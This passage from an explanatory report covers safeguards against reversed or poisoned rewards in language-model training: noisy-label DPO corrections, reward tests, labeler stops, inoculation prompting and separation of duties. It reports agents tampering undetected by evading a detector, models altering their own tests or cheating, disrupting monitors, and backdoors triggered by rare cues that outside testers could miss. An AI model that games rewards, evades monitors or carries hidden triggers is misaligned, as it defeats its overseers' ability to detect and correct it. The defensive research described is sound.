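The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline, which the better decoupled agent matched. Using approval and not planning ahead for it produced much of the improvement over standard training, even without decoupling.

The detector had caught every case of tampering when the researchers tested it on a separate agent. But the agent being trained learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A detector that works well on existing behavior may fail once it becomes part of the reward.

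The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward. A person would find the job harder because they would have to judge actions without seeing the results. Some graders, such as programs that check code by running it, can't judge an answer without carrying it out, so decoupling wouldn't have stopped the models that altered their own tests.

### Correcting for wrong labels

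Preference data allows a more statistical defense. If labels flip at random and we know how often, we can undo the effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for direct preference optimization. Let $L$ be the usual loss for a pair as labeled, $L'$ the loss with the label swapped, and $\varepsilon$ the flip rate. Their loss is

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

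Write $A$ for the loss under the correct label and $B$ for the loss under the wrong one. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the average of the numerator is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A-\varepsilon B\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B-\varepsilon A\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)A$$

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $A$, the loss on clean data. For a simplified kind of policy, the bound on the error after this correction is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. The correction therefore requires more data as labels get noisier. Keeping the bound at its clean-data level takes about 2.8 times as many pairs when 20% of labels are wrong, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. At 50%, $1-2\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

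Xu and colleagues built FA-DPO for flip rates that vary from pair to pair. It estimates each pair's rate from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable they are to the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating this estimate. When the estimated rate for a pair exceeds one half, the method treats the label as backwards and trains the model toward the answer labeled as worse.

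With 40% of labels flipped, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% after ordinary DPO and 66.6% for the best rival method. For a smaller model, Chowdhury's correction did slightly worse than no correction (47.7% against 51.9%), since the flips were not uniformly random. But the conditions favored FA-DPO, because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method fits, using some of the same features. The proofs also depend on each other. One shows that the language model comes out right if the flip estimates are accurate, and the other shows that the flip estimates converge if the language model is already accurate.

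Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give pairs different weights instead. Suppose 90% of honest raters prefer answer A, but flipped labels have reduced this to 74%. Counting each label for A about 3.2 times as heavily as each label for B restores the original nine-to-one ratio. They proved that training can find such weights in an idealized setting where clean preferences are available to check them against.

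Clean labels are scarce, so the practical version instead translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then adjusts each pair's weight so that the model ranks the two answers the same way under both wordings. In tests on summaries with 40% of labels flipped, an AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of ordinary DPO 61% of the time, compared with 52% for Chowdhury's method. On dialogues with the same flip rate, the two methods did about equally well, because the new method could barely distinguish correct pairs from flipped ones. Their average weights were 0.52 and 0.50, compared with 0.72 and 0.33 on summaries with 20% of labels flipped.

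### When an adversary picks the labels

The bounds for majority votes and quantilizers allow for an adversary because they hold wherever the errors fall, as long as there are at most $q$. Chowdhury's guarantee assumes that labels flip at random, so it doesn't cover an adversary who chooses which ones to flip.

The attacker who concentrates on medicine doses cuts the share of those labels that favor the safe answer from 90% to 30% by flipping only 1.5% of the whole dataset. A correction that assumes a uniform flip rate of 1.5% turns the 30% into $(0.30-0.015)/0.97$, or about 29%, which is slightly further from the true 90%. A method that estimates each pair's flip rate could do better, but only if the reversed pairs differ detectably from the others. In Puri and Prakash's 1,000 reversed pairs, the sound and harmful answers were about equally long, so length would have been of little use in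 estimating which pairs were flipped.

If an adversary can flip most of the labels, the same labels can fit two opposite preferences. For example, if 74% of labels favor A, perhaps 90% of people prefer A and someone flipped 20% of the labels, or perhaps only 10% prefer A and someone flipped 80%. No method that uses only the labels can distinguish these cases. Someone who knew that 80% were wrong could reverse them all, so the harm comes from not knowing whether more or less than half were flipped.

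Comparing a model's answers with each other doesn't show whether the reward is correct either. A model that reliably prefers harmful advice will prefer it under both wordings of a prompt, so it passes the consistency check of Qu and colleagues. FA-DPO relies partly on the model's own judgments early in training. If most of the preference labels are false, they will have shaped those judgments too, unless the model already preferred the correct answers.

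| Method | Adversary picks a minority of labels or readings | Adversary controls most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Observation from a safe state | Guarantee holds | Guarantee holds |
| Majority vote | Holds if honest reports outnumber false ones for every item | Fails |
| Quantilizing | Holds, but weakens quickly as the false share grows | Almost nothing left |
| Decoupled approval | Holds only if every rating shifts by the same amount | The same |
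| Correction for a known random flip rate | Fails | Fails |
| Flip rate estimated for each pair | Holds only if the estimates are accurate | The same, but accurate estimates are much less likely |

OpenAI's 2019 bug belongs in the last column, since it reversed every score after the labelers had done their work. The first row shows what would help, and a small number of trusted comparisons would usually be enough to detect a complete reversal. Suppose a working reward model agrees with trusted people on 75% of pairs, so a reversed one agrees on 25%. With 21 trusted comparisons, the reversed model would have less than a 1% chance of agreeing on a majority. A reversal confined to medicine doses would pass this check unless some of the 21 pairs were about doses.

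## What protects a training run in practice

Developers can catch a complete reversal before training begins by running a few answers that people have already judged, some clearly good and some clearly bad, through the reward code and checking that the good ones score higher. They need to repeat the test after every change to the code. A reorganization of the code introduced OpenAI's 2019 bug, so a test run the week before would not have caught it.

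### Testing the reward before it trains anything

Checking the reward model alone isn't enough, because a sign can flip after the reward model produces its score. The table shows which of four checks would catch four different faults. For the check in the last column, developers take one training step on a copy of the model and see whether the good answer becomes more likely.

| Fault | Reward model scores good answer higher | Final reward is higher for good answer | Drifting from the reference model lowers final reward | One training step makes good answer likelier |
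|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped preference labels | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Sign flipped on the score only | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Sign flipped on the whole reward, including the KL penalty | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sign flipped in the loss | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The training step catches all four because it measures the effect on the model directly. The other checks help developers find the fault.

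Detecting a reversal confined to one subject requires trusted answers on that subject. Repeating the 21-pair test for each of 50 subjects takes 1,050 pairs. Even a sound reward model that agrees with people 75% of the time has a more than one-in-four chance of failing at least one of the 50 tests, so after a failure the company should test more pairs on that subject before it cancels anything.

Developers can run a similar test on a program that grades code, giving it both correct solutions and known cheats. Any cheat that passes reveals a loophole. The test only catches tricks that somebody has already thought of, and models trained with rewards have found others.

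A second person can also review each change to the reward code. Correct training code often contains a minus sign, so a reviewer can easily miss a wrong one. It is safer for the reviewer to ask for the test results than to check the signs by eye. Review can also stop an insider acting alone, if nobody can approve their own changes and the training machines run only approved code.

### Knowing where labels and reward models came from

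Official guidance on AI security deals mostly with tampering. The FBI's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), a joint government guide, covers the data that organizations use to train and operate AI systems. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), its main recommendations for outside datasets are to check where the data came from, authenticate the source, use digital signatures and screen for malicious or inaccurate material. It also recommends that organizations require vendors to verify the integrity of the data they supply.

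In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, expanded their guidance on AI supply chains. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the agencies treat models, data and software as parts of the supply chain, and warn of poisoning, hidden backdoors and manipulated models. Their advice therefore applies to reward models downloaded from public collections.

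A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. It would reveal that someone had swapped the labels on the way from the labeling company to the developer. But it doesn't show that the labels were right when they were signed, and the publisher of a reversed reward model could sign that too. A signature also gives little protection to the customer of a dishonest training platform, because the platform can check the signed data and then train on an altered copy.

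Records of who supplied each label help most after something has gone wrong. If one rater turns out to have reversed all their labels, a developer with good records can delete that rater's work and train again. Without those records, the developer may have to throw away the whole dataset.

### Letting any labeler stop the run

After its bug, OpenAI proposed a safeguard modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeler stop a training run that was going wrong. This suited the project because labelers judged fresh samples during some of its runs, and their answers typically came back within about 30 minutes. If 20 labelers had seen the explicit text and each had a 10% chance of reporting it, there would have been an 88% chance of someone stopping the run.

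Labelers will occasionally stop a run by mistake. If each of the 20 labelers did so on one working day in 1,000, the company would lose some time about every 50 working days. That is tolerable if the run can resume from a saved copy.

OpenAI also recommended collecting labels in large batches, with training in between. It had found quality control difficult when labels had to come back quickly, and it often didn't notice that label quality had dropped until a run had finished. The pauses between batches would also give people time to read samples before the next round.

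Stopping a run this way depends on somebody reading what the model writes. When a program or a reward model supplies all the rewards, there may be no labelers to stop the run, so the company would have to pay people to read samples. The safeguard works best against accidents and crude tampering, where the output is plainly bad, and worst when the labelers share the mistake, as they did when they came to prefer copied summaries.

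### Defenses built into fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can change how the training works. Kaczér and colleagues compared five such changes on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, then tested it on general questions.

Two of the methods penalize changes to the model. One adds a KL term to the loss, and the other penalizes changes in the model's internal activations.

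A third method, persona steering, adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. Because the added direction already makes the model act more evil, training on bad examples changes the model itself less. Inoculation prompting does much the same by instructing the model to be evil during training.

The remaining method mixes good examples into the customer's data. Kaczér's team first picked them at random, then looked for the ones that would do most to counteract misalignment. They scored each candidate by

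$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $L_{\text{al}}$ is the loss of a well-behaved model on the answer, $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ keeps very small losses from dominating. If the well-behaved model has a loss of 1.0 on two answers and the misaligned models average 1.5 on one and 1.1 on the other, the scores are about 0.5 and 0.1. The answer with the higher score is the more useful because a misaligned model would be unlikely to write it. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the team removed them.

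The table shows the smaller model's results, averaged over the four kinds of bad data. The last column comes from a separate experiment that rewarded a three-billion-parameter model for correct arithmetic. That model scored 66.3% before training.

| Defense | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Arithmetic accuracy after training on rewards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 90.7% |
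| KL term | 1.6% | 1.3% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on internal changes | 18.8% | 17.8% | – |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 38.3–66.0% |
| Random good examples (5%) | 2.2% | 18.5% | 91.3% |
| Selected good examples (5%) | 1.0% | 13.4% | – |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 91.0% |

The KL term can prevent useful learning as well as harmful learning. When Kaczér's team taught models arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the harder versions, but with the KL term accuracy stayed at 1% or below. The KL term did not cause this problem when they trained a model to answer questions in Faroese.

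Persona steering worked well when the model trained on written examples but failed when it trained on rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers while the evil direction is active, which probably makes good answers rarer and leaves fewer of them to reinforce.

Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing selected good examples into the training data, which adds about 5% to the cost of training. Dubiński and colleagues object that data mixing could hide misalignment in their own experiments until a prompt resembled the bad data. Each misalignment figure also comes from a single training run.

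These defenses suit a company that trusts itself but not its customers' data. The arithmetic experiment used a sound reward, so it shows the defenses' drawbacks but not whether they would protect a model from a reversed reward. The KL penalty gave little protection in the HarmRLVR experiments.

### Asking for the behavior nobody wants

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but often still used capitals, the habit that the instruction didn't mention.

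Models were then trained on insecure code, harmless cheating or unpopular tastes, with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow habit they were trained on. An instruction of similar length and style that didn't mention bad behavior had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues also tested a backdoor, using 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the request and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. An instruction saying that the assistant turned malicious when it saw an unusual token largely disabled the backdoor. Writing the instruction didn't require knowing the trigger or which examples were poisoned, but it did require suspecting that there was a trigger, because instructions that didn't mention one worked much less well.

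Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model gives a bad answer with probability $p=\sigma(z)$. One training example pushes $z$ upward with a strength of

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log\sigma(z)=1-p$$

If the model gives the bad answer 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10.

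*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on code written only to pass visible tests, flattery in mathematics, toxic replies on Reddit, and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the coding test, every training example was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions tested, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It could still learn how to write code from the cheats. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually gave better protection after it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. But the method can be fragile. In the flattery test, changing one word of an instruction made it much less effective.

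Both teams trained their models on written examples, and results from training with rewards conflict. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% by using inoculation during reinforcement learning, and has started using the method to train Claude. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried six instructions on the smaller Olmo model. It learned to cheat with all six, and did so soonest when it was told to cheat. The inoculated versions were the most misaligned on two tests, one of whether the model would disrupt a monitor and one of whether it would frame a colleague.

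The institute's researchers call this result less clear than Anthropic's. They ran each instruction only once, and they used a KL penalty that their later experiments suggested may reduce misalignment on its own. The result is too little evidence to overturn Anthropic's finding, but it is a reason not to assume the method works on every model.

### When the inoculation leaks

An inoculated model has learned to behave badly when instructed to, but other instructions can unintentionally trigger the same behavior. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, then found that telling it to be truth-seeking or honest brought back some misaligned answers. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model.

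The researchers also inoculated ten versions of GPT-4.1 against the data that had made the model take on Hitler's character. Without any instruction, seven of them gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models that weren't inoculated. With the inoculation instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In some versions, an instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the character back.

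Training on a model's own answers reduced the leak. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using wrong answers written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. When they repeated the inoculation instruction in the test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, lowering the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. These two factors may partly explain Anthropic's good results, since its models wrote their own answers and reasoned before giving them.

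Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to stop the leak by inoculating only part of the data, a method they call stratified inoculation prompting. In their experiments, most training examples showed a wanted habit and an unwanted one together, such as financial advice that used technical terms and was also reckless. They took the 5% of examples that were free of the unwanted habit, paired them with a wide range of ordinary instructions, and repeated them to fill a quarter of the training. They inoculated everything else. The model therefore saw many examples of good behavior in response to instructions that didn't ask for bad behavior.

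The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after training on three kinds of harmful advice.

| Training | Financial | Extreme sports | Medical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0 | 33.9 | 59.9 |
| Inoculation of every example | 28.5 | 11.0 | 29.3 |
| Stratified inoculation | 12.6 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Clean examples only, full-sized dataset | 17.4 | 4.0 | 11.7 |
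| The clean 5% only, used once | 4.0 | 6.3 | – |

These percentages count only coherent answers, and fewer than 40% of answers were coherent after stratified training on financial advice. Models also still gave the harmful advice itself under ordinary instructions. On a scale from 0 to 100, reckless financial advice averaged 79 with ordinary inoculation, 29 with the stratified version and 4 after training on clean data alone.

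The last row shows a simpler option, throwing the bad data away. Across the team's six experiments, a model trained once on the clean 5% learned only 56% as much of the wanted habit as one trained on a full set of clean data. Stratified inoculation reached 97%. Repeating the small clean set for as long as the other training raised the 56% to 91%, with less leakage than the stratified method, but nearly half of the resulting financial answers were unusable. A company worried mainly about inverted values might reasonably accept the weaker skills.

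Stratified inoculation also depends on how accurately the data is sorted. Dymkiewicz's team found that leakage rose substantially when bad examples were mistakenly put in the clean set, but hardly changed when clean examples were inoculated, so it is safer to keep doubtful examples out of the clean set.

One extension made the unwanted behavior depend mostly on a secret password, which a company could then delete from users' requests. This gives users less access to the behavior, but the model then has something very close to a deliberate backdoor, and the company has to trust everyone who knows the password.

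Another approach replaces the instruction with a small add-on network. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes how researchers train the add-on to show the unwanted trait, attach it while the main model learns, and then discard it. This method produced fewer unexpected backdoors than instructions did and could suppress traits that no instruction reliably brings out. It is unclear how much better it works overall.

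All these versions of inoculation require developers to know roughly what might go wrong. They help when a flawed reward has a known loophole that is hard to close. They offer little against an accidental sign flip, since anyone who knew about it would fix the code.

### Repair after training

A developer who finds bad behavior after training can retrain the model on good examples. About 120 examples removed nearly all the misalignment that OpenAI's researchers could measure in their insecure-code model. In Dubiński's experiments, a little misalignment remained even after 10,000. In one of those models, it was concentrated in two of the eight test questions and appeared only when the prompt resembled the original training data, so an average across all the tests could easily miss it.

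Retraining also needs a reliable source of examples or rewards. If the fault was in the code that calculates the reward, retraining with the same code will repeat it. Going back to a copy of the model saved before the fault is safer, provided someone knows when the fault began. OpenAI pointed out in 2019 that human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers, which made it easy to start again from the original GPT-2 each time. Restarting a modern reasoning model's long training run would cost far more.

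Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, lose control over any later training. Some try to harden the weights so that retraining the model for harm fails or takes much longer. *TamperBench* (2026) tests such protections against many kinds of attack, and notes that a few harmful examples can suppress refusals and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple methods can break existing defenses. It is largely unknown how well hardened weights would resist reinforcement learning, although rewards alone were enough to undo ordinary safety training.

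### Who can switch the safeguards off

Most of these safeguards protect honest developers from mistakes or from outsiders. They differ in whom the developers still have to trust.

| Safeguard | Accident | Tampering | Flawed reward | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on known answers | Strong | Good on the subjects tested | Finds known loopholes | Whoever judges the answers and runs the tests |
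| Second review of code | Good | Stops a lone insider | Weak | The reviewers |
| Signatures and records | Weak | Good against later changes | None | Whoever supplies and signs the data |
| Stopping by any labeler | Good if the output is plainly bad | The same | Weak if labelers share the mistake | The labelers, and managers who respect a stop |
| Defenses built into fine-tuning | Untested on sign flips | Good against customers' bad data | Untested | The company that runs the training |
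| Inoculation prompting | None | Partial, if someone suspects the behavior | Promising for known loopholes | Whoever writes the instruction and sorts the data |
| Retraining on good examples | Partial | Partial, since hidden triggers can survive | Partial | Whoever supplies the examples |
| Hardened weights | None | Weak | None | The original developer |

A customer of a company's fine-tuning service can't remove the defenses built into it, but someone who downloads the weights can leave out all of them. An insider in charge of the whole run could delete the tests, approve a change alone, sign corrupted labels and ignore a labeler who wanted to stop. None of this would require technical skill beyond what the job demands. Loss functions that correct for flipped labels wouldn't help either, because the insider could remove the correction or reverse the reward afterward.

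Splitting control among teams makes a training run harder to corrupt. One team could write the reward code, another hold the trusted answers, and a third decide whether to release the model. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of corrupting each team independently, the chance of corrupting all three would be one in 1,000. It would be much higher if all three reported to the same dishonest manager.

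Outside testing is the main safeguard that such a manager can't switch off, as long as the testers use their own questions and receive the same model the public will use. They would probably catch a crude reversal. But a manager who expected the test could train the model to misbehave only on a rare cue, and the testers would then depend on detection methods that still miss many hidden behaviors.
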